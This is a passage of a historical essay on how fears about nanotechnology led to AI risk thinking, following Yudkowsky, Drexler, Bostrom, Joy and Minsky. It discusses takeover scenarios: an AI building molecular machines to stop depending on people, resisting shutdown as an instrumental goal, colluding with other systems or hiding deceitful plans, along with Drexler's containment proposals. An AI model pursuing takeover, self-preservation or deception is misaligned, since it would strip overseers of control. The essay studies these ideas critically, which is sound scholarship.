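- 10²¹ operations a second and 10¹⁶ bytes if he had to rely on brute force. He described this as a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed, which implies 10¹⁷ for one human mind.
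- 10²⁴ operations a second and 10¹⁹ bytes to evolve a population of AIs. That is enough for a thousand minds of the previous kind.

The middle figure, 10²¹, matches Drexler's estimate in *Nanosystems* for one compact parallel computer. Yudkowsky may have had that machine in mind, but he did not mention it, and two people could arrive at such a round number independently.

The first two goals conflict because nanocomputers and nanoweapons both need assemblers, so hurrying the computers also hurries the weapons. The previous August, Yudkowsky had expected military replicators three months after nanotechnology arrived. Now he needed the world to stay peaceful for a couple of years, about eight times as long. Drexler's shield had raised the same problem. Drexler hoped the leading force would keep the peace in the meantime, but Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to.

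The computers turned out not to need assemblers. In 2018 the American supercomputer Summit, built from ordinary chips, passed 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If that threshold was right, AI never needed the link to nanotechnology that created the bind, and could have been developed without bringing the weapons any closer.

### The gathering of May 2000

The Foresight Institute expected about 200 people in Palo Alto from 19 to 21 May for its spring meeting, "Confronting Singularity". In *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), the organisers said they would explore what people could know about a singularity and how they might influence it. They disagreed with those who thought nobody could see past one.

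The Foresight Institute's programme the previous autumn had covered safety guidelines for nanotechnology but not for AI. Its *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists a session on "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI", led by Peter Voss. He asked members to assume that AI with human-level understanding was possible and likely within five to thirty years. Such an AI could redesign itself better than people could, and could also reprogram its own main goals. Voss found it hard to see how anyone could contain or outsmart it, whether it acted directly or persuaded people to act for it. He suggested asking what values a rational machine would develop, how its surroundings would shape them, and whether built-in motives would prevail in the end. The session presented a full account of AI risk two months before the Singularity Institute was founded.

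Josh Hall, the moderator of sci.nanotech, offered a session on the ethics of machines. He warned against creating "hyperintelligent superhuman sociopaths" and doubted that fixed rules would prevent it. He pointed out that corporations hire clever people to get around tax laws, and that a clever machine would get around its rules too. He wanted machines that wished to do right, but admitted that philosophers could not agree on what was right.

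The organisers also hoped that Minsky would lead a discussion with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, on when machines would match the human brain. The notes for the discussion put the necessary hardware at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and included the question of whether self-improvement would run away or slow down. The programme lists Minsky as tentative. The captions to the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) name Drexler and Joy but not Minsky or Yudkowsky, so it is uncertain whether the latter two attended.

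Yudkowsky certainly meant to go. Just after midnight on 18 May, the day before the meeting, he released a new version of his paper on seed AI in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000). "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", he wrote, and if he could get it printed he would "take it to Foresight". According to Timelines, he rushed it out for the gathering. Foresight also published his notice of the paper on Nanodot. It was among the earliest posts there but apparently not the first, since it appears above several others in the Foresight Institute's *Name This Server!* (2000), including one recommending Freitas's paper on gray goo to people coming to the meeting.

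Brian Atkins, who founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky that summer, did attend. He told the Extropians that the gathering was great for meeting people and finding funding, but that he had learned little and thought most participants knew less about the singularity than he and others on the list did. He was surprised at how conservative many of them were. Members of the Extropians' list seem to have already gone further with the subject than the institute whose founder had introduced many of them to it.

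### The Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines. The Atkinses supplied the early money. The institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

It is unclear how the three of them met. Foresight could have brought them together at the gathering, which took place only nine weeks before the founding, but Atkins and Yudkowsky were both active on the Extropians' list and could have met there at any time. The Foresight Institute's *Help with IF Claims on Protein Synthesis* (2000), published on Nanodot that July, included one item that Yudkowsky had forwarded and another that Atkins had posted to the Extropians. Yudkowsky had been looking for a founder and a funder since at least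 January, when he wrote that he was extremely reluctant to run an organisation himself. The gathering may have helped them settle their plans, but Yudkowsky already had the idea for the institute.

By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, because he now believed a small private team could build the seed AI without first creating an industry. When Natasha Vita-More asked that month whether the institute would do research on the singularity or promote a belief system, Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

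Foresight continued to help Yudkowsky. In April 2001, he announced on Nanodot that donations to the Singularity Institute were now tax-deductible, and reminded readers of a singularity group at that weekend's gathering (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). In the front matter of *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), Drexler, as chairman of Foresight, credited the Singularity Institute with beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

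Minsky's position had also become a little clearer. In the winter of 2000–2001, the Foresight Institute quoted an article from the technology site ZDNet. Its reporter wrote that Minsky agreed extinction by robots might be "just around the corner", and that he was encouraging AI experts to take part in Foresight's work. The remark about extinction goes well beyond anything in his foreword, but the words are the reporter's. Minsky had also argued in 1994 that if robots inherited the Earth, they would be humanity's children, so he may not have considered such an extinction a disaster.

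## How the main fear moved from nanotechnology to AI, 2000 to 2026

In its April 2000 issue, *Wired* published a long essay that warned a much larger public about runaway replicators and superhuman robots. Its author, Bill Joy, was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had spoken at Foresight's first research conference. He feared nanotechnology and robots about equally. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute that July, and within a few years Yudkowsky had come to treat AI as the main danger and nanotechnology as something an AI might use.

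### Joy's essay and Foresight's reply

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group could also use these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require.

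*Engines of Creation* was one of Joy's main sources. It calmed him when he first read it in the mid-1980s, because if nanotechnology was going to solve most problems anyway, he saw less reason to stay up all night working on them. He used to challenge people to design a vampire with nanotechnology, with extra credit for an antidote. He raised ethical questions at the 1989 conference, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from individual molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its chapters on danger. He had remembered roughly the part that Minsky described in the foreword.

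Hasslacher's news was weak evidence about assemblers, because a molecule can work as a switch without a machine that places molecules one by one. Joy still thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

His worry about robots came from Kurzweil, whom he met at a conference in 1998, and from Moravec's books. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and thought it a small step from one intelligent robot to a species of robots that make improved copies of themselves. Like Drexler, he discussed replicators and thinking machines together, but the copying alarmed him most in both. His main argument would not cover a program that out-thought everyone without ever copying itself.

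Joy did quote one passage that does not involve copying. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and Joy had found it in a book by Kurzweil. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes so complex that switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

Joy considered Drexler's safeguards naive. He wrote that an active shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was supposed to protect. He proposed *relinquishment* instead, giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. A treaty followed in 1972, but the precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty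 and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that technologies with commercial uses would be even harder to police.

Several people in Foresight's circle replied. Glenn Reynolds, a member of the institute's board, argued that dangerous uses might have the advantage while nanotechnology was new, but that people could probably contain them once it matured. The Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* warned that limits on research might hold back the useful technologies and so lengthen the "window of vulnerability". The institute also publicised an interview in which Merkle argued that relinquishment could not work. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More called the idea unworkable and "ethically appalling", and expected it to produce authoritarian control without achieving its purpose.

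Reynolds's argument holds only if defence eventually wins and limits would slow defenders at least as much as attackers. Joy doubted that any shield could be ready in time. Neither man had much evidence, since nobody had built the weapon or the defence.

They disagreed less than this language suggests. Drexler, Merkle, Miller and Peterson had all taken part in a February 1999 workshop in Monterey that led to the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines for nanotechnology. Kurzweil pointed out in *Communications of the ACM* that the guidelines already asked researchers to relinquish machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Joy wanted to limit knowledge itself, but Kurzweil thought that abandoning whole fields would only push the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it.

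In a press release, the Foresight Institute quoted Drexler's 1986 prediction that the approaching breakthroughs would one day seize public attention, and that people's chances would be better if they had a sound set of ideas ready. Joy's essay had now drawn that attention. Foresight had ideas ready for replicators, but Yudkowsky was only beginning to see that people needed them for AI too.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

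In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would do what was right, because it would understand morality better than people do. His 2008 series of essays describes how he lost this belief. The essays are memoirs written to teach a lesson, and he mentions that people who were there have already corrected his memory once. Emails from 2000 and 2001 support the main points.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, traced his first doubts about technology to a debate in 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts were saying that nanotechnology would be easy to defend against, some of them with unbreakable diamond walls. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life on Earth was at risk, and he decided that people had to build AI as fast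 as possible, before nanotechnology arrived. If he remembers this correctly, he was already planning to build a superhuman AI at full speed, and fear of Drexler's technology only gave him a new reason.

Yudkowsky's next doubt seemed minor. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he thought in 2000 that a superintelligence would do the right thing if there was any right thing to do. But if life turned out to be meaningless, nothing would be right or wrong, and some people might still prefer that the AI not kill them. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was presumably one of them. Yudkowsky did not want to take money from someone who might regret giving it, so he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine. That forced him to treat morality as an engineering problem. On 6 November 2000 he admitted to the Extropians that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about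 the issue because he had assumed by default that morality was objective.

The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a treatise of nearly book length. Yudkowsky rejected any safeguard that depended on the AI staying weak or believing something false, because it would fail as the AI grew more capable. He wanted the AI to understand what its programmers were trying to achieve well enough to correct their mistakes. In one example he discussed, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the Solar System into a computer to do it. People who hear this example know at once that the AI's action would be unfriendly, and Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could come to understand whatever it is in people that lets them see this.

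In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had given up the idea of a huge open-source project but kept the rest of his strategy, and still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He also repeated the standard arguments against relinquishment. Because he thought of Friendly AI as a backup, he could admit a 10 percent chance, and then a 20 percent chance, that he had been wrong about superintelligence without rethinking the plan.

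The argument that finally changed his mind came from a science fiction story he was trying to write, as he explained in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. The story involved a physical effect that made a particular outcome happen by constraining the events that led up to it. This effect was not a mind, and it had not evolved. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw all three as *optimization processes*, which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An intelligent machine does this in the following way:

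1. It takes in information and builds a model of which actions lead to which outcomes.
2. It scores those outcomes with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each one a number.
3. It takes the action that it expects to score best.

More intelligence improves the model and the search for good actions, but it does not change the scoring rule. A machine that values only paper clips could therefore understand human morality perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. Yudkowsky now saw that his 1997 design would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with nothing to power. Presumably this is because such tools help with almost any goal, so a machine that had not yet found its true goal would keep collecting them.

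The argument is good evidence that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but it does not show that a bad one is likely. To support that, Yudkowsky further claimed that acceptable goals are a very small target among all the possible ones, so programmers who do not know exactly what they are doing will miss it. Critics reply that today's developers are not aiming blindly, because they train AI on vast amounts of human writing and it picks up human ideas of right and wrong. Yudkowsky answers that a machine can know what people value without valuing it. This is a fair point about what is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often training instills the values as well as the knowledge.

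The 2002 argument largely specified the dangerous goals that Drexler's 1986 warning had left open, and it did not rely on nanotechnology. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that for years he had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity but had thought of the singularity itself as invulnerable. In late 2002 he decided he was not ready to build an AI and should stop until he was.

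### Which technology should come first

Meanwhile, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was ranking the ways humanity might end. He presented a paper on the subject at Foresight's gathering in April 2001 and announced a revised version to the Extropians on 12 May (Bostrom 2001, *Existential Risks*). He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In the published version, *Existential Risks* (2002), he thanked Atkins, Freitas and Hanson for comments and Joy for discussions.

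In 2002, Bostrom listed causes of sudden extinction in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody might shut down, and accidental gray goo came sixth. He meant the order mainly as a starting point for discussion, but it shows that even a careful author who took AI seriously still ranked nanotechnology above it. He used Drexler's term "active shield" for a defence against destructive replicators, and agreed with him that such a replicator would be easier to build than the shield.

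Bostrom doubted that bans on profitable technologies could succeed. He instead proposed *differential technological development*, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He treated superintelligence as a special case because he thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, whatever they did. If it came before nanotechnology, it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and a working defence. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, and some people preferred uploading as a route to superintelligence.

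Yudkowsky had made much the same argument to the Extropians on 13 January 2001, four months before Bostrom's announcement. He added that nanotechnology would make AI more dangerous, because anyone with a nanocomputer could produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to the same small circle, so it is hard to tell whether one took the idea from the other.

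Some algebra, which is not Bostrom's, shows what the argument requires. Let *n* be the chance that people survive nanotechnology without an AI's help, and *s* the chance that the first superintelligence is safe. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence eliminates the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance is *n* × *s*. If superintelligence comes first, their chance is *s*. Since *n* is less than 1, superintelligence should come first, however small *s* is.

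This assumes that *s* is the same in both cases. A project that hurries to beat nanotechnology has less time to make its AI safe. If the chance of a safe AI is *s*₁ for the hurried project and *s*₂ for a later one, hurrying is better only when

*s*₁ > *n* × *s*₂

Suppose the later project would have a 60 percent chance of success. If people have a 50 percent chance of surviving nanotechnology, the hurried project is the better choice when its chance of success exceeds 30 percent. If their chance of survival is 90 percent, that threshold rises to 54 percent, which leaves little room for carelessness. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom recommended superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but care takes time, and he did not say how much speed to give up for it.

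Yudkowsky's brute-force argument is a reason to think *s*₂ would be low. He pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI* that more computing power makes an AI easier to build, but not obviously a friendly one. But ordinary chips have since supplied enormous computing power without nanotechnology, so people would have faced this problem whether AI or nanotechnology came first. And because nobody built an assembler in those years, the danger from replicators was practically zero, so speeding up AI gave no protection to make up for any loss of safety.

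The argument also depends on whether anyone can make a superintelligence safe. In January 2001 Yudkowsky said that humanity's chance of survival was the product of three probabilities: that AI comes before nanotechnology, that Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to build an AI succeeds in making it friendly. For illustration, if each is 80 percent, the product is 51 percent, and if the last one falls to 10 percent, it is about 6 percent. At the time he wrote, "I think I know how to build a Friendly AI", but by the end of 2002 he no longer thought so.

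With odds that low, refusing to build either technology starts to look better. Yudkowsky had rejected that option in 2001 because people would have to hold technology back forever. He warned that people who panic about a small risk may run into a larger one. They might turn down a plan with a 20 percent risk of extinction in favour of one with a 5 percent chance of no risk and a 95 percent chance of a 90 percent risk. The second plan's overall risk of extinction is 85.5 percent. This comparison favours building AI only if AI is the plan with the 20 percent risk.

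Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised an objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably not be the first to build it. Another reader answered that there is no point in building it sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both points are sound, and together they mean that a careful group cannot protect anyone through its own care alone, because the outcome depends on how the first group to build powerful AI acts.

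### Nanotechnology as a tool for AI

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected AI systems to help people design assemblers. By 2003 Bostrom was listing molecular manufacturing among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop for itself. He cited Drexler's book for what the technology could do, such as provide very powerful computers and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

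Yudkowsky made nanotechnology a central step in his argument in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. It answers the objection that an AI is only a program and has no hands. He argued that an AI much better than people at engineering could design molecular machines that they cannot yet design. It could use existing industry to obtain the first crude ones, which would then build better ones, as in Drexler's 1981 plan. The AI would then have its own equipment and no longer need people. It would also think so much faster than people that they would lose before they could react. Yudkowsky stressed that the AI would not have to hate people to harm them, since they are made of atoms that it could use for something else.

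This combines the two dangers that Drexler had described separately. The machines that cover the Earth are still replicators, but they now carry out an intelligence's plans. The scenario brings back den Otter's objection that an AI would be a worse weapon than goo.

The weak point is the claim that a machine could design such things mainly by thinking. Drexler and Smalley never settled how many reactions a mechanical arm could control. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the research on building with diamond-like materials in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and found a small field that had largely stalled, with few experimental results. An AI would have to fill in the missing data, and Drexler had recognised in 1986 that faster thinking would not speed up slow experiments.

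Yudkowsky replies that the argument never depended on diamond machines in particular. In the 2008 chapter, he allowed that some other way of building things quickly would do. Living cells already prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, which was also Minsky's answer to sceptics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, argue that people can predict that a much more intelligent opponent will win even if they can't predict how. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion, although nobody can say in advance which moves will win. Their book includes a story about how an AI might take over, which they offer as one of many possible illustrations.

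This reply refutes the claim that AI must be harmless if assemblers are impossible. The comparison with chess is less convincing, because chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start with very few. Without a rapid way of building things, it would depend for years on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Those people would have more time to notice a problem, and they could still switch the AI off. But they might be unwilling to if they could no longer manage without it, as Kaczynski's passage describes. Nanotechnology therefore matters more to how fast an AI could take over than to whether it could.

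Speed was also the main subject of a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which was later collected as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson doubted that one AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, and expected progress to spread among many competing groups. In Yudkowsky (2008), *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said that his argument did not need a takeover within a week, and he thought two years would still be fast enough. A processor that performs two billion operations a second carries out about 10¹⁵ operations in sequence in a week, and about 10¹⁷ in two years. He also wrote that a machine that improved itself this way would be unfriendly by default, which is close to the opposite of what he had believed in 1997.

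His policy has changed as much as his forecast. He and Soares want governments to agree to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere, and to destroy data centres that violate the agreement if diplomacy fails. This is a form of relinquishment, though far stricter than Joy's. It also resembles a proposal in *Existential Risks*, where Bostrom argued that other countries might have to use force against one that refused to regulate assemblers. The reason for both proposals is that a single failure could be fatal, so governments cannot wait for proof of the danger.

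Critics often bring up Yudkowsky's earlier record. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, recounts his 1999 forecasts under the motto "Gotta go fast". The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust his dates and his confidence. They are weaker evidence against the 2002 argument, which does not depend on when anything arrives.

### Drexler's alternative

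Drexler had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it appeared, but his later work took a different direction. He moved to Oxford and joined the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. In 2019 the institute published his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which he argued that people were wrong to picture advanced AI as one enormously capable agent with its own plans.

Drexler started from the way engineers develop AI. They build systems for particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and they increasingly use AI to help build the next ones. As this work becomes automated, progress can speed up enormously. The improvement happens across an industry of tools and methods, so no single program has to rewrite itself. Drexler called the result *comprehensive AI services*. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including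 developing new services on demand. Each would have a limited task, a limited budget and a deadline.

The limits are there for safety. An agent with a goal that stretches far into the future has a reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any such goal. A service that has an hour to design a bridge and is judged only on that design gains nothing by surviving into the next day. Drexler accepted that people could build dangerous agents. He thought they would not need to, and that they would have powerful services to help contain any rogue agent.

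He also returned to the problem of AI systems that cooperate against people. He proposed that developers could make this difficult by training the systems differently, giving them different information, keeping them from communicating and rewarding some of them for exposing the errors of others. This is more specific than the checks he had proposed in 1986, and it deals directly with the danger of a weakness that all the systems share. It still depends on developers keeping the systems apart when letting them share everything would be cheaper.

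The strongest objection to Drexler is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that customers would prefer systems that act to systems that only advise. A program that trades shares by itself will beat one that waits for a person to approve each trade. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose what to try next. Companies have since deliberately built agents and sell them as a way to hand over long jobs with little supervision. This is evidence against the idea that the industry would keep to narrow services on its own, but it does not refute Drexler's claim that people could get most of the same benefits from bounded systems if they chose to.

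Drexler has continued the argument in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays that runs into 2026. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he wrote that people expect intelligent machines to have drives because every intelligent thing they know is an animal. Evolution selected animals for survival, but developers select AI systems for doing tasks well. He would have AI carry out large projects as big organisations do, with some systems proposing plans, others criticising them, and people choosing which to pursue one stage at a time. Yudkowsky's argument does not require animal drives, because a machine that pursues any large, long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nothing like evolution produced it. The two men disagree mainly about whether people will build machines with such goals, on purpose or by accident.

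Much of Drexler's later thinking about AI goes back to *Engines of Creation*. The AI services he describes are a broader form of technical AI and resemble the Agora, his market of specialised programs. He still expects automated research to speed up further research, and he still worries at least as much about what states will do with powerful technology as about what it will do on its own.

Drexler has dropped other parts of his earlier argument. He no longer needs a copied brain to explain how machines could become intelligent, or assemblers to make them fast. He has also replaced the leading force, which was supposed to keep everyone safe by staying ahead, with an argument for cooperation between rivals. If advanced AI and manufacturing make the world a thousand times richer, a country with half of the world's wealth becomes a thousand times richer by sharing peacefully. Seizing everything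 would only double that wealth, and the country would risk losing it all in a war. The argument works best for governments that mainly want wealth and security, and less well for those that want to dominate others or fear that their rivals do.

### Foresight's AI programme

The Foresight Institute now funds AI safety work. Its approach is closer to Drexler's than to Yudkowsky's. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Peterson, Miller and Allison Duettmann, who runs the institute, argued for a world in which many people and AI systems keep one another in check through secure computing and voluntary exchange. Miller had been working on that idea since his papers with Drexler in 1988.

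The institute's grants in 2025 and 2026 reflected the same preference. They supported research on computer security and cryptography, on how large numbers of AI systems might cooperate safely, and on using AI to speed up safety research. They also supported work on brain-computer interfaces and whole-brain emulation, which developed from the uploading that den Otter had preferred to Yudkowsky's AI. The projects are mostly small and outside the large AI companies.

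Foresight also set up two centres, which it calls nodes, in San Francisco and Berlin, where researchers get funding, office space and computing power to work on AI for science and safety. The institute lists molecular nanotechnology as one of several fields it hopes AI will advance.

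## How much of AI risk thinking came by this route

In 1951, four years before Drexler was born, Alan Turing warned that machines might take control from people. The founders of the Singularity Institute could have found their main worry in lectures and papers that were not influenced by *Engines of Creation*. Whether they did depends on what particular people read and whom they talked to, which historians and critics of the movement have mostly not studied.

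### The historians and the critics

In *The Visioneers* (2012), a history of O'Neill, Drexler and their patrons, the historian McCray calls the two men "visioneers" because they worked out a vision of the future in engineering detail and then recruited supporters and publicists for it. According to Reason's review, *Premature Prophets*, McCray sees the movements for space colonies and nanotechnology as reactions to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome on the exhaustion of the world's resources. The reviewer found this convincing, as did Cyrus Mody in a *Nature* review quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Drexler gave a chapter of *Engines of Creation* the report's title, which supports McCray's view. The Times Higher Education reviewer thought "visioneer" was a fuzzy category because all sorts of people who build new technology have visionary moments.

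McCray's thesis explains Drexler's hopes better than his fears. As a young engineer, Drexler had read a report that the world was running out of resources. That gave him good reason to look for abundance in space or nanotechnology, but no reason to expect machines smarter than their owners. McCray's book is also mainly about space colonies and nanotechnology, with AI as a side issue.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence, immortality and space empires rest on poor science and give very rich men an excuse to neglect present problems. His evidence bears on whether the predictions are plausible and who benefits from them. It is much weaker on where the ideas came from, because a billionaire who repeats an idea in 2025 could have picked it up from almost anyone.

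In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace them back to Anglo-American eugenics. They point to people, donors and ideas that recur from one movement to the next, and to Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and also led the British Eugenics Society. The movements do overlap, as Foresight and the Extropians did. But people often join a movement because they already agree with it, so membership alone can't show where they got their ideas. This ancestry also doesn't explain warnings about AI from people outside these movements.

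Other writers start from mainstream science and rely little on Drexler. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell presents controlling AI as a problem that Turing and Norbert Wiener recognised long ago. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, compiled the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). It includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill everyone but one man, and Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines built to protect people interfere with everything they do. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a summary by pedrochaves and others based on Muehlhauser's work, begins in 1863, when Samuel Butler suggested that machines could replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth.

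Muehlhauser's timeline also includes a 1948 remark by John von Neumann. He thought that simple machines could build only machines simpler than themselves, but that machines above some level of complexity might copy themselves or build something better. The replicator and the seed AI are both special cases of this idea. A timeline like this shows who had an idea first, but not whether anyone read it.

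### Turing, Wiener, Good and Moravec

Turing gave his warning in a Manchester talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but did not explain what they would want. Because Turing cited Butler, at least this link in the timeline is more than a resemblance.

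Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, addressed that question in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that because a machine may act too fast for people to step in before it has finished, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He had already identified the choice of goal as the difficulty before Drexler's 1986 warning, which left the machines' goals vague.

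I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, supplied the argument about self-improvement in his 1965 paper. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task will also be better at designing machines, so it can design a better machine, which can do the same in turn. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building it early. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 2000, but his reason was nanotechnology.

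Yudkowsky credits Good with the idea. In an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he restated it with a little algebra. Suppose an improvement of size *δ* makes an AI clever enough to find another of size *kδ*, and so on. The total gain is

*δ* (1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …)

If *k* stays at 0.9 (the numbers are not his), the improvements shrink toward zero and their total approaches 10*δ*. If *k* stays at 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement is about 117 times the size of the first. The outcome depends on whether *k* stays above 1 for long enough. He does not mention molecules anywhere in the argument.

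Hans Moravec's ideas are harder to separate from Drexler's, because *Mind Children* (1988) appeared after *Engines of Creation* and Moravec had reviewed Drexler's book. But Moravec had published much of his argument in the magazine *Analog* in 1979. He estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, then used the falling price of computers to predict when machines would match the brain. He expected robots to succeed humanity as its descendants, and he mostly welcomed this.

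These ideas could easily have reached the singularitarians without Drexler. Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 essay on the singularity, and Moravec's web pages carried a copy of the essay under the title *Technological Singularity*.

### Minsky's own warnings

Minsky wrote about machines that escape control two years before his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, which does not discuss them. He did so in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981), a story in which people enter a computer network as if it were a world of magic. His own text of the afterword survives as Minsky (1984), *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*.

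In the afterword, Minsky predicted that people would stop spelling out procedures for computers and would instead express their intentions, which large, intelligent programs would turn into working code. He thought this would be risky. Someone who leaves the choice of means to a servant may discover too late that the servant misunderstood, as in W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, where wishes come true in dreadful ways. Minsky also thought people deceive themselves when they believe they know exactly what they want and merely have trouble putting it into words. He denied that anyone has a single, pure set of wishes.

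He thought a worse risk was that lazy people would be tempted to build goal-seeking programs that made themselves more powerful, partly to avoid working out their own desires. "The slightest accident of careless design" would then be enough for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

This explains how an AI might go wrong more fully than Drexler did in 1986, and it is closer to what Yudkowsky came to believe after 2002. So Minsky knew of the danger when he left it out of the foreword. His examples in 1984 came from fiction: Williamson's story, the computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, Clarke's HAL and Vinge's own villain. Wiener had also used *The Monkey's Paw* as a warning about machines. Minsky had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* as a student, but he recalled in *Smart Machines* that most of it "seemed like old stuff" to him.

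In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Drexler recalled a conversation with Minsky about AI from about 1990, when Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might set out to convert the resources of the universe into computers. Drexler wrote that this sharpened his understanding, but he dated his concern about AI to about 1977, when he began studying molecular machines. If his memory is right, Minsky clarified a concern that Drexler already had.

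Around the same time, Drexler outlined to Minsky some ways of managing untrustworthy AI. Minsky told him to write them up, but Drexler put it off for about twenty-five years. The 2015 report develops one of these ideas. An advanced AI would rewrite a learning system as the smallest program that could still learn. Vocabulary and other facts about the world take up space and cannot be guessed, so the rewriting should strip them out, along with any plans that depend on them. Engineers would then teach each copy only what it needed for one job.

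A deceitful system might hide its plans in parts that look essential. Drexler answered that the rewriting would replace those parts with simpler ones that did the same job, so nobody would have to understand what was removed. That assumes the AI doing the rewriting is honest. He also suggested going back to an earlier, harmless version if there was any doubt, which works only if people can recognise one.

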